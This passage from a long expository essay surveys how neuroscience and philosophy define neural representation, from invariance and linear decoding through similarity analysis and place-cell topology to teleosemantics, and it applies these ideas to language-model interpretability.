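Shifting the first image to (0,3,1,0) changes its matches with the second template to 3, 4, 1, 0, and the maximum is still 4. *Approximate Hubel-Wiesel Modules and the Data Structures of Neural Computation* (2015) states that in general, transforming the input only reorders the matches, and pooling ignores order. The unit with the first template gives the same output for the two images because it outputs only the value of the brightest pixel. The second unit distinguishes them because it responds to bright pixels that are neighbours. Both units give the same output for (3,1,0,0) as for its mirror image (3,0,0,1), but a third with the template (2,1,0,0) gives 7 for the first and 6 for the mirror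 image.

Anselmi and colleagues built a general theory on this. Several kinds of pooling are invariant, and each keeps part of the information in the full set of matches. Averaging the matches keeps the least. Both images above have an average match of 2 with the template (1,1,0,0), and no other template would separate them, because for any given template the average depends only on an image's total brightness. Averaging the squared matches separates them (6.5 against 5). The number of templates a system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects it must tell apart, so going from a thousand objects to a million roughly doubles the number of templates.

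The theory also explains how a system could recognise a new object in positions where it has never seen that object. Comparing a shifted image with a fixed template gives the same number as comparing the original image with the template shifted the other way. A brain that has stored many views of familiar objects as they moved can therefore use those views as templates to recognise a face in new positions after seeing it once. This invariance can be exact for shifts, changes of size and rotations within the image. Turning a head in depth brings new surfaces into view, so under the theory the invariance is only approximate, and the templates come from similar objects such as other faces.

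Too much invariance is also a fault. A reader of digits that ignored every rotation would confuse 6 with 9.

### Untangling objects in visual cortex

DiCarlo and Cox describe the same problem geometrically. They treat each neuron's firing rate as one axis of a space, so the whole population's response to an image is a single point. For the output of the retina, this space has about a million axes. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels over a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. A second face has its own manifold, and a linear decoder separates the two faces by placing a flat boundary between their manifolds.

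In the retina, no flat boundary can separate the surfaces, because they are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The information is still there, since the surfaces don't touch. DiCarlo and Cox generated face images with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, and found that even these changes badly tangled the pixel patterns. They argue that successive visual areas gradually flatten and separate the surfaces, so that a flat boundary is enough in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects.

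In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) tested whether such a boundary exists. They recorded from more than 300 sites in two monkeys that passively viewed 77 greyscale objects, and fitted linear decoders to the spike counts between 100 and 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared. With 256 sites, the decoders classified new presentations into eight categories with 94% accuracy (chance was 12.5%) and identified the exact object with 72% accuracy (chance was 1.3%). More elaborate decoders did hardly any better. The decoders did substantially worse when Hung and colleagues replaced the categories with arbitrary groups of objects, so the responses separated some groupings better than others.

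Hung and colleagues tested invariance by fitting the decoder to objects at one size and position, then using the same weights after the objects were moved or resized. Accuracy fell by less than 10%. This test is stricter than fitting a decoder at every position, because such a decoder might rely on different neurons for different positions. According to Hung and colleagues, a decoder fitted to the primary visual cortex can also distinguish the objects, but it would not work at new positions.

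A linear decoder could also recover an object's position and size from the same neurons, at least coarsely, whatever the object was, so the population had kept this information. DiCarlo and Cox consider this an advantage and deny that the goal is invariance in single neurons. A population has enough dimensions to keep the manifolds apart along some directions while lining up their poses along others. Separate decoders can then recover identity regardless of position and position regardless of identity. In this respect, the cortex looks more like the response (s, n) than the response (s, e).

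Hung and colleagues' experiment is limited because they recorded from most sites at different times and combined the data as if the noise at each site were independent. It also shows only what information was available to downstream neurons, which may not use it. It doesn't explain how the cortex untangles the manifolds. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, attribute rapid recognition to a largely one-way cascade of processing, but say that its algorithm is still poorly understood.

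### Neurons that respond to a person

Single cells with striking invariance exist further on, in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded there from eight epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of people, animals, buildings and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of whatever had made a unit respond.

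One unit in the hippocampus fired about five spikes for each picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was almost silent for other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit, in a different patient, responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Her photograph and her written name have no shapes in common, so pooling over shifts and sizes cannot explain this unit's responses. Quian Quiroga and colleagues think the responses reflect learned association.

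Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same individual, building, animal or object more consistently than to random groups of pictures. Eight of the 132 responded selectively to both a person or object and its written name. These cells are often called concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argue that each cell probably also responds to things the patients never saw in the experiment, because some units responded to two different people, and a set of about a hundred pictures is very unlikely to include the only thing a cell responds to. They therefore reject the conclusion that the brain has one such cell for each person we know. By "invariant", they meant that a unit fired mainly because of different pictures of one individual, which is a much weaker condition than responding the same way to every picture of that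 individual.

In one patient, a recording in the hippocampus showed responses to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name and to the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. The response to the temple was wrong for the building shown but consistent with what the patient took it to be. This gives some reason to speak of misrepresentation, whereas the face-and-outlet unit gave none. The case does not show that recognition depends on these cells. People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally, and the cells may matter more for remembering whom one has seen.

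### Directions in language models

Researchers who study language models usually look for a feature in a direction rather than in a single unit. The *linear representation hypothesis* says that an activation h is roughly a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of one feature:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

If the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, a weighted sum of the activation with v₁ as its weights equals f₁ exactly. This sum is invariant to every other feature, even though the activation changes with all of them. A model may hold more features than it has dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be perpendicular and each weighted sum includes some interference from other features. The interference causes little error if only a few features are present at once.

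The best-known early evidence came in 2013 from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who represented words as lists of numbers learned from text. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen", as if gender were a single direction. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, from the activations of Llama 2 models. Nonlinear probes did little better. That same year, Kiho Park and colleagues showed how one definition can cover the different senses of "linear", such as reading a feature with a probe and changing it by adding a vector.

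This is good evidence that many features have directions, but not everything a model computes with is an independent one-dimensional direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. A weighted sum and a threshold can separate Tuesday from the other days, since a straight line can cut off any one point on a circle. But no single direction gives the order of the days, because Sunday must be next to both Saturday and Monday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curve that winds through several dimensions.

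Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, are a stronger exception. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences and reported in 2024 that the smallest ones marked each item's position by the size of its contribution to the activation, with no separate direction for each position. A circle or a curve lies in a small flat subspace that a probe with a few outputs can isolate, but items stored by size have no such subspace of their own.

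Linear decodability also doesn't guarantee invariance. In *Still No Lie Detectors for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true. The probes did well on statements like those used to fit them and badly on negated versions. A direction that tracked truth should have kept working when statements were negated, as the monkeys' neurons did when position changed.

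### Inputs that a network confuses and people do not

All these tests change a nuisance variable that the experimenter chose, so they can miss other changes that a network ignores. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Jenelle Feather and colleagues extended the idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded a trained network's activation at one stage for a natural image or a speech recording, then adjusted noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activation. They kept the result only if the network also gave it the same label as the original.

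People could generally recognise metamers made from a network's early stages. Metamers from late stages were often unrecognisable and looked or sounded like noise to people, though the network classified them as confidently as a spoken word or a photograph of a dog. This held for vision and hearing, and for networks trained with and without labels. Training networks to resist small input changes designed to fool them made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but a gap remained. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers that people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and the task does not require ignoring it.

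This seriously complicates the view, because a late layer might pass every test of invariance to position, size and lighting, support a near-perfect linear decoder for "dog", and still respond to an input with no trace of a dog in it as it does to a dog. "Dog" would then describe the layer's response well for natural photographs but not for a wider set of inputs. The same problem arose with the unit that fired for faces and outlets.

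A defender can reply that the networks were never trained on such inputs, and that people have metamers too, such as different textures that look alike in the corner of the eye. Nobody can search a living brain for metamers as efficiently as Feather and colleagues searched their networks. Vedant Nanda and colleagues also found that changing the objective of the search could make the same network's invariances look either humanlike or alien. In 2024 Feather, David Lipshutz and colleagues instead compared models by finding the small image distortions to which the models' sensitivity differed most. These distortions exposed differences due to architecture and training without requiring a model to classify noise as an object.

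In language models that keep the whole prompt, no two different texts produce exactly the same activations (that is, no texts are exact metamers). A defender of the invariance view must therefore look in these models for something that reads the activations and ignores differences between them.

### Is a weighted sum a fair test?

The case for linear decoders rests on what a neuron can do. A neuron receives signals through connections of different strengths, adds them up and fires if the total is high enough, and a unit in an artificial network typically does much the same. If a feature is linearly decodable, one cell in the next area could in principle extract it. Pohl and colleagues distinguish using a decoder to model how the brain reads a response from using it as a statistical tool to measure sensitivity. The best decoder for measuring sensitivity is the most powerful one the data can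 support, but a decoder used as a model should be no more powerful than the brain's own readout.

Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder may be too weak for this purpose, because single neurons can combine their inputs in nonlinear ways. It may also be too strong, because connections in the brain are sparse, and a feature that a decoder recovers only by weighting thousands of cells might be unavailable to any real neuron. Hung and colleagues' result is more convincing in this respect, since about 100 sites were enough to identify the category 81% of the time. In a language model, a unit can draw on the whole activation, but much of the information moving between positions in the text passes through narrower channels that keep only some directions.

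A linear probe can also succeed when the labels have nothing to do with the network's activity. With d recorded activities, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. A probe on an activation with 4,096 numbers could therefore perfectly sort 1,000 prompts that were labelled at random. To show that the activation carries information about the labels, the probe must beat a chance baseline on new prompts.

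Allowing the reader any nonlinear map would answer the objection that the view is too strict, but it would also remove the difference between this view and the information view. Baker and colleagues observe that the rest of the visual system is itself a decoder that can read object identity from the retina. They compare the retina's activity to an encrypted file, which one might say represents its contents only for someone with the key. If the whole visual cortex counts as the key, the retina represents faces, just as it does on the information view.

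## The view that a signal represents by preserving relations

On the structural view, neural responses represent stimuli because relations among the responses match relations among the stimuli. A nautical chart represents a coast in the same way. If one harbour is twice as far from the lighthouse as another, its mark on the chart is twice as far from the lighthouse's mark. The responses don't have to be made of the same material as the stimuli, just as the chart doesn't have to be made of rock and water. The view applies to a set of responses, because a single response to a single stimulus has no relations to preserve.

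### Second-order isomorphism

The idea's usual name, second-order isomorphism, comes from Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman's *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970). An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two sets that preserves relations. A first-order isomorphism would hold between an object and its own representation, matching the parts of a square, for example, to the parts of its representation. Shepard and Chipman looked instead for a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

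Shepard and Chipman (1970) asked people to judge how similar the shapes of 15 American states were, for all 105 pairs, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. People's internal representations of the states must therefore roughly preserve the similarities among the shapes. For example, the representation of Colorado must be more like that of Wyoming than that of Florida, but it need not itself be rectangular.

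Preserved relations also help an animal judge new stimuli. If a new berry evokes a response close to the one for a berry that made the animal ill, the animal has a reason to avoid it. If each berry evoked a distinct but otherwise arbitrary response, the animal could still recognize familiar berries, but it could not use its responses to judge a new one.

Shepard and Chipman worked with judgements, but the same comparison works for neural responses. Take tones at 200, 400 and 1,600 Hz. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the tones lie log₂(f/200) = 0, 1 and 3 octaves above the lowest. Suppose that two neurons respond to them with (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4), in some unit above their resting rates. The straight-line distance between two responses r and r′ is

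d(r, r′) = √[(r₁ − r′₁)² + (r₂ − r′₂)²]

The distance between the responses to the lower two tones is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. For the upper two it is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, and for the lowest and highest it is √(3.24 + 5.76) = 3. These equal the distances between the tones in octaves, so one table of distances describes both the tones and the responses.

| | 200 Hz | 400 Hz | 1,600 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
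| 200 Hz | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 400 Hz | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,600 Hz | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The responses (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) have the same table, although the second neuron's response is now always 0. Three patterns of activity across a million neurons could also have this table, as could three activations in an artificial network.

Scrambling a neuron's firing rates across stimuli makes no difference on the information view, but it can on the structural view. Suppose a neuron's rates for four rising tones change from 10, 20, 30 and 40 spikes per second to 30, 10, 40 and 20. The rates for the lowest and highest tones used to differ by 30 spikes per second, more than those for any other pair, and now differ by only 10, as little as those for any other pair. On the structural view, the neuron has stopped representing how the tones are ordered in pitch.

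The view also partly explains how a representation can be wrong. Suppose the 400 Hz tone once evokes (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 units from the response to the lowest tone and 1 unit from the response to the highest. That is where the response to an 800 Hz tone belongs. Because the other responses fix the scale, there is a reason to say that this one misrepresents the tone as an octave too high, much as a chart can misplace one harbour and still be a chart of that coast.

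However, someone has to choose which relations to compare. The distances between the three tones are 200, 1,200 and 1,400 hertz, a ratio of 1:6:7. The responses preserve the distances in octaves but distort those in hertz. With only three tones, the difference is easy to miss, because the two sets of distances have the same rank order and a correlation of 0.93.

### Representational similarity analysis

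Neuroscientists turned the table of distances into a method called representational similarity analysis. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) sets out its mathematics. The researcher presents K stimuli, records from P neurons, and averages each neuron's responses to repetitions of the same stimulus. This gives a grid with one row for each stimulus and one column for each neuron (or, in brain scans, for each voxel, a small block of tissue). The researcher then calculates the distance between every pair of rows, which gives K(K − 1)/2 distances, or 4,950 for 100 pictures.

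The researcher then builds a second table for the same stimuli. It can come from another brain area, a layer of an artificial network, people's similarity judgements or a theory's predictions. The researcher correlates the entries of the two tables and estimates a chance baseline by shuffling the stimulus labels in one of them. The method is attractive for comparing brains with artificial networks because it does not require matching individual neurons across the two systems, and the systems can differ in size.

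If the noise is Gaussian, independent between neurons, and has the same spread for every neuron and stimulus, the distance d between two average responses determines how often the best possible decoder confuses the two stimuli. When the noise has a standard deviation σ and the stimuli are equally common, the error rate is Φ(−d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the decoder would confuse the tones at 200 and 400 Hz 16% of the time, those at 400 and 1,600 Hz 2% of the time, and those at 200 and 1,600 Hz about once in 700 trials.

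Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that under these conditions the full table determines how well any feature of the stimuli can be decoded, by a linear decoder or a more powerful one. The structural view therefore arguably includes much of what the other two views measure. Real noise often doesn't meet these conditions, because the variability of a neuron's spike count usually grows with its firing rate and noise in different neurons is often correlated. Taking the square root of the rates roughly corrects for the growing variability, and a further transformation removes the correlations. The choice of distance also matters. One common distance, 1 minus the correlation between two responses, ignores their overall strength and would be zero for the tones at 400 and 1,600 Hz.

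The best-known results concern the inferior temporal cortex. *Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) discusses studies in which this area's responses to animate things resemble one another more than they resemble its responses to inanimate things. Within the animate group, responses to faces cluster together, as do responses to limbs. The arrangement is broadly similar in humans and macaques.

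Each entry in these tables is one number for a pair of whole objects, so a table can show that the response to a face differs from the response to a hand without showing that anything in the response corresponds to the nose being above the mouth. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, who helped develop the method, also don't treat a matching table as sufficient for representation. They say that calling a response a representation implies that later neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour.

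### Finding the structure without the stimulus

An experimenter who builds a distance table knows which stimulus produced each response. In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space* (2008), Carina Curto and Vladimir Itskov asked how much structure they could recover from spikes alone. They used place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field.

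The procedure needs only a list of which cells fire at about the same time, because cells that fire together must have overlapping fields. It draws a point for each cell, joins two points with a line if their cells fire together, and fills in a triangle wherever three cells fire together. A theorem in topology guarantees that the resulting figure has as many holes as the area the fields cover, as long as each field and each overlap is one patch without holes. A hole in that area is an obstacle the animal has to walk around.

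Suppose four cells have fields around a square corridor. Neighbours fire together, opposite cells never do, and no three cells fire at once. The figure has 4 points, 4 lines and no triangles. For a connected flat area, the count is

holes = 1 − (points − lines + triangles)

which gives 1 − (4 − 4 + 0) = 1, so there is an obstacle in the middle. Now replace the obstacle with open floor and add a fifth cell there, whose field overlaps each neighbouring pair of the others. The figure gains a point, four lines and four triangles, and the count is 1 − (5 − 8 + 4) = 0. (Larger groups of cells add further terms.)

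Curto and Itskov tested this on simulated place cells in arenas with different numbers of holes. They also estimated distances from the pattern of co-firing and recovered a map of the arena that was accurate except for its overall scale. They could follow the simulated animal on this map without using the location of any place field. An observer with no access to the outside world could in principle do the same, but would have to assume that each field is a single patch.

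In *Toroidal Topology of Population Activity in Grid Cells* (2022), Richard Gardner and colleagues looked for a shape in real recordings. Each grid cell, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires at many places that form a triangular grid across the floor. The cells belong to groups called modules, within which the grids have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If the rat moves by exactly one grid step, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. Theory therefore predicts that the module's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is the shape formed by joining the opposite edges of one repeating tile.

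Gardner and colleagues recorded from rats with probes that pick up hundreds of neurons at once. One module had 149 recorded grid cells, so the population response at each moment was a point in a 149-dimensional space. They reduced this to the six dimensions that captured the most variation. They then in effect linked points closer than some threshold, raised the threshold step by step, and noted which loops and cavities survived over a wide range of thresholds, since accidental gaps between points soon close. One connected piece, two separate loops and one cavity survived, as expected for a torus. A ring would have one loop and no cavity, and a sphere would have a cavity and no loops. The torus was also present during sleep, and cells kept their positions on it relative to one another from waking to sleep and from one environment to another.

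This is strong evidence of stable structure in neural activity, but the room was not a torus. The activity preserves small movements, because a short step across the floor is a short step on the torus. It does not preserve all the distances in the room, since two places one grid spacing apart produce the same response in that module. An observer who applied Curto and Itskov's procedure to one module, assuming that each cell has a single field, would conclude that the rat's environment was a torus. The torus also persists in sleep, which suggests that its shape comes from the connections between the cells. Neural activity can therefore have a shape that the stimulus lacks, and finding out which relations the two share requires comparing the activity with the animal's movements.

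### Weekdays on a circle

Similarly, Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active components from a large learned set, and looked for groups of components that together traced out a shape. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between neighbours, 1.56 between days two apart, and 1.95 between days three apart, so it rises with the number of days between them.

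They also tested models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions. When they changed the circular part of the activation, the answers changed accordingly, so the circle had a causal role in producing the answers.

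Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark later reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three models arrange numbers along a related shape, a helix, which combines a line with circles of several periods. In 2026 Dhruva Karkada and colleagues offered an explanation for why models arrange months in a circle. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and Karkada's team proved that this regularity produces a circle in simple models that learn words from such counts. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

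Their explanation raises a difficulty for the structural view. The circle matches both the order of the months in the calendar and the distribution of month names in text. A model trained on text encounters the calendar only through that text. The match alone doesn't show whether the model represents times of year or patterns of word use, just as the responses to three tones could fit octaves and come close to fitting hertz.

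### Gładziejewski's conditions

The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski proposed stricter conditions in 2015 and 2016, and much of the recent debate starts from them. A vehicle V in a system S is the vehicle of a structural representation of a target T if and only if:

1. V is structurally similar to T.
2. That similarity lets V guide what S does about T.
3. V can still do so when it is decoupled from T, meaning that T isn't currently affecting it.
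4. S can detect errors in V.

A nautical chart meets all four conditions. Its marks are arranged like the coast, a more accurate arrangement makes a safe voyage more likely, a sailor can use it to plan the voyage at home, and running aground is a sign that the chart is wrong. The second condition also gives a way to show that a representation's content matters. If making V more like T improves the system's chances of success, and making V less like T worsens them, then what V represents affects the system's behaviour.

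In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin (2023) argues that nobody has found anything in neural activity that meets these conditions. He interprets structural similarity generously, requiring only that the parts of the vehicle match parts of the target one to one, and that one relation among the vehicle's parts match one relation among the target's parts. He excludes contrived ways of dividing things into parts because, with enough freedom in choosing the parts, almost anything can match anything of the right size. Max Newman made this objection in 1928.

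Facchin starts with single neurons. If a neuron's burst of spikes represents an oriented bar by preserving the relations among the bar's parts, some part of the burst must correspond to the bar's left end. No neuroscientist claims this, and there is no obvious way to divide the burst into parts. A single neuron's response is more like the sound of a smoke alarm, which signals that something is present without modelling it.

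Cortical maps look much more promising. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the body is laid out in order across the somatosensory cortex. Facchin replies that the brain may not use the layout we see in a diagram. If someone moved the neurons around but kept all their connections and response properties, behaviour should stay the same. He cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who gave rats infrared sensors wired to the somatosensory cortex. The wiring followed the layout of the body in some rats but not in others. The first group learned faster, but all the rats reached a high success rate. This experiment supports his reply less strongly than the thought experiment does, as Facchin partly admits, because different wiring also changes which sensor drives which neuron.

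A defender can give up physical position and appeal instead to how place cells activate each other. As Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations*, neighbouring place cells are no more likely to represent neighbouring places than any other two. But cells with nearby fields tend to activate each other, and that relation affects what the system does. Facchin replies that the match between neurons and what they represent is not one to one. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, and neurons in the motion area MT respond to a stimulus's position, size, speed and depth as well as its direction. A map with a single dot for both Paris and Rome can still be a map if its other dots are in order, but Facchin thinks it would no longer be one if nearly every dot stood for several places.

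Facchin's last main target is the kind of structure that similarity analysis finds. He accepts that the set of a region's possible responses can be structurally similar to a set of stimuli, but denies that this set is a vehicle. The parts of a chart all exist at the same time, but a population of neurons can produce its responses to the three tones, (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4), only one at a time. The table of distances between them exists only in the researcher's computer. Facchin argues that a set of responses spread over time is an abstract object, and that an abstract object can't be a working part of a brain.

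If he is right, philosophers who explain cognition by describing the brain's mechanisms must either stop treating structural representations as real parts of those mechanisms or give up that kind of explanation. But his conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He rejects the idea of an inner chart, present all at once, whose parts and relations match the world's. He allows that each response might get its content from its place in a set whose relations match those of the stimuli, which is close to what Shepard and Chipman proposed and is all that the example with the tones requires.

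### Replies open to defenders

The simplest reply is to define a structural representation as a collection of representations from the start. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines it this way, with a relation among the vehicles representing a relation among the things they represent. Facchin objects that the collection is still abstract. A defender could answer that the vehicle is the connections between cells, which last from moment to moment. These include the connections that make one place cell activate another and those that seem to hold a grid module's activity on a torus. Facchin doubts that connections can be the vehicle, because each one usually contributes to storing many contents at once. This is a fair description of many networks, but experiments are needed to determine whether it prevents a particular set of connections from matching a particular set of distances.

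Mamak and Miłkowski keep the conditions on similarity, action and error detection, and reject a strong reading of decouplability. Someone looking at a cup is coupled to the cup the whole time, and they see no reason why this should stop the visual response from representing it. They also loosen the requirement of a one-to-one match. They start from two classifications, each of which sorts particular items into types. Let b be a neural response, f(b) the stimulus that evoked it, a a type of stimulus such as "animal", and g(a) the matching type of response, such as a cluster of similar patterns. The two classifications match perfectly when, for every b and a,

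f(b) is of type a if and only if b is of type g(a)

In other words, a response falls in the animal cluster exactly when an animal evoked it. Real brains don't meet this condition perfectly, so Mamak and Miłkowski require it to hold only for some responses and some types, and allow membership in a type to be a matter of degree.

On this account, a neuron can respond to several properties without being defective, because the same activity can belong to several classifications at once. One downstream process can use it for shape and another for motion. The system can then compare these sources and treat a disagreement as a sign of error. This is a good answer to the complaint about place cells and odours, but it weakens the first condition. A match that needs to hold only for some responses and some types is very easy to find, so what counts as a representation now depends mostly on the conditions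 on action and error. Mamak and Miłkowski accept something close to this. They think similarity analysis detects real structure at low resolution, as a crude chart does, but can't establish representation until someone shows that the structure affects the processes that detect errors.

Artiga doubts that preserved structure is what makes something a representation. He orders possible definitions by strictness, starting with one on which a matching structure merely helps to explain how the system uses its individual states. Most defenders of the view find this definition too weak, because simple detectors meet it. Suppose a cell in a cricket's ear fires at a high rate when a bat's ultrasound is present and at a low rate when it isn't. The two rates stand in a relation, and so do the two conditions. The cricket would escape just as often if a drug changed the high rate from 50 times the low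 one to 100 times, provided that each rate still occurred in the right condition, because the cricket uses the individual rates rather than the relation between them.

A stricter definition requires that the system's success improve or worsen as the match between relations does, a test Artiga takes from earlier writers. In his example of learned associations, bees pass this test. Bees that learn to expect nectar from yellow sunflowers do better in the long run than bees that learn to expect it from flowers a child has painted pink, because only the first association matches a lasting connection in the world. Few people would call such an association a map. Artiga's further definitions each add a requirement. Some part of the system must be sensitive to the relation, then the system must also perform several kinds of operation on its vehicles, and finally it must be able to use them offline,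 without current input from the target.

Place cells plausibly meet the strictest of these requirements. Before a rat runs along a path, the cells for that path can fire in the order that the rat will pass through their fields. If the rat compares such sequences and chooses the shortest, it is using relations among the cells to learn about relations among places it isn't in.

Artiga thinks this leaves defenders with two options, each with a drawback. They can accept a weak definition and count the cricket's cell as a structural representation, but this gives up the contrast between maps and detectors that made the view attractive. Or they can insist on a strict definition, but then offline use may be what makes the rat's place cells look like a representation, since detectors preserve relations too. He also doubts that the added features belong together. A body clock is only a detector of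 the time of day, yet it can keep time for days without daylight, which is a kind of offline use.

The second option seems better, and the worry about it is overstated. A rat could not compare routes by comparing sequences of cells unless the sequences matched the routes. The structure therefore explains why the planning works, though it may not be enough to make something a representation, and offline use may be what convinces people that the rat has one. A direct test would be to scramble the order in which the cells fire before a run, without changing any cell's place field, and see whether the rat starts to choose longer routes.

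## The view that a signal represents only if the system uses it

Many philosophers and some neuroscientists want evidence that a system uses a signal before they call it a representation. For example, scrambling the firing order of place cells would test whether a rat uses that order. By this standard, the cochlear microphonic represents nothing. Neither does a racing heart, if it speeds up to move more blood and not to signal excitement to anything else.

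"Use" can mean a state's present effects on the rest of the system, which an experimenter can measure. It can also mean the purpose the state acquired through evolution or learning. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea rely on the second meaning because they want to explain how a representation can be wrong.

### The disjunction problem

A brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog looks like a good candidate for representing dogs. But suppose a horse in fog sets off the same state. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents "dog or horse in fog", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this puzzle to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the *disjunction problem*.

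Dretske's notion of information makes the problem especially clear. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, it is factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present. In its simplest form, the definition requires the probability of a dog, given the state, to be exactly 1. Suppose the state has occurred 98 times for dogs and twice for horses in fog. Then

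P(dog | state) = 0.98

P(dog or horse in fog | state) = 1

The state only ever carries the information "dog or horse in fog", even when a dog is present, so it is never wrong.

Requiring only a high correlation doesn't solve the problem, because the disjunction still correlates better with the state than dogs do, as "face or outlet" did. Counting only what happens in clear daylight doesn't solve it either, unless someone can explain why daylight is the right condition without assuming that the state represents dogs. Correlation also can't single out the dog from other stages of the causal chain, because the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina precede the state as reliably as the dog does.

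Functions supply the missing standard, because a thing can fail to perform its function. The needle of a fuel gauge follows the height of a float in the tank, so it would also rise if someone filled the tank with water. The gauge would then be wrong, because its function is to indicate fuel, even though the needle responds to both liquids.

Engineers gave the gauge its function, and philosophers usually explain the functions of brain states by their history. According to Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Millikan looks at the *consumer*, the part of the system that acts on the state, and asks what must be true of the world for the consumer to succeed as its ancestors did. These theories are called *teleosemantics*. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, summarises Shea's version, in which a state represents a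 feature when its correlation with the feature helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If the dog state exists because it helped people deal with dogs, its response to the horse is an error.

### Flies, food or spots

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that fire when any small dark object, whether or not it is a fly, moves through their part of the visual field. The frog's optic tectum receives these signals and controls the strike at prey. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs also tried to catch cardboard cutouts that looked and moved roughly like worms.

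Most people accept that the frog uses this signal, but they disagree about what it represents. Whether a given strike counts as a mistake depends on what the signal represents.

| Content of the signal | Cardboard speck | Edible beetle | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct |
| Fly | error | error | correct |
| Food | error | correct | correct |

Millikan's approach suggests that the frog's signal represents food, because striking helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing. Karen Neander focused on what the visual system has the function of responding to, and so took the signal to represent a small, dark, moving thing. On her account, the frog's eye works properly when it responds to passing cardboard, and the frog fails to get food because of its environment. Harding notes that philosophers who share Neander's view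 usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations.

The frog's ancestors lived where small dark moving things were mostly edible, so natural selection did not favor frogs that could tell the edible ones from the rest. The cardboard experiments show which features trigger the strike, but they can't settle what the signal is for, because each side of the debate expects the frog to strike at the cardboard.

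### Pressing on the eye

Anyone who presses gently on a closed eye sees patches of light, called *phosphenes*. In *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein take phosphenes as evidence that pressure makes retinal ganglion cells fire. These are the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Suppose one neuroscientist thinks they represent only light and another thinks they represent both light and touch. The usual test is to find a stimulus for which the two hypotheses predict different responses, so they record from the cells while pressing on the eye. The cells fire, which supports the second hypothesis, yet neuroscientists think this hypothesis is absurd. Similarly, alcohol changes the activity of the balance organs in the inner ear, but nobody concludes that those organs represent recent drinking.

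Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neural data can decide by itself between two hypotheses about representation. A scientist can always classify a response that doesn't fit a hypothesis as a misrepresentation. If a cell in visual cortex fires for anything long and rope-like, one scientist may say that it represents snakes and misrepresents garden hoses as snakes, while another may say that it correctly represents both as elongated objects. More recordings won't settle this, because the two scientists disagree about what the cell is for.

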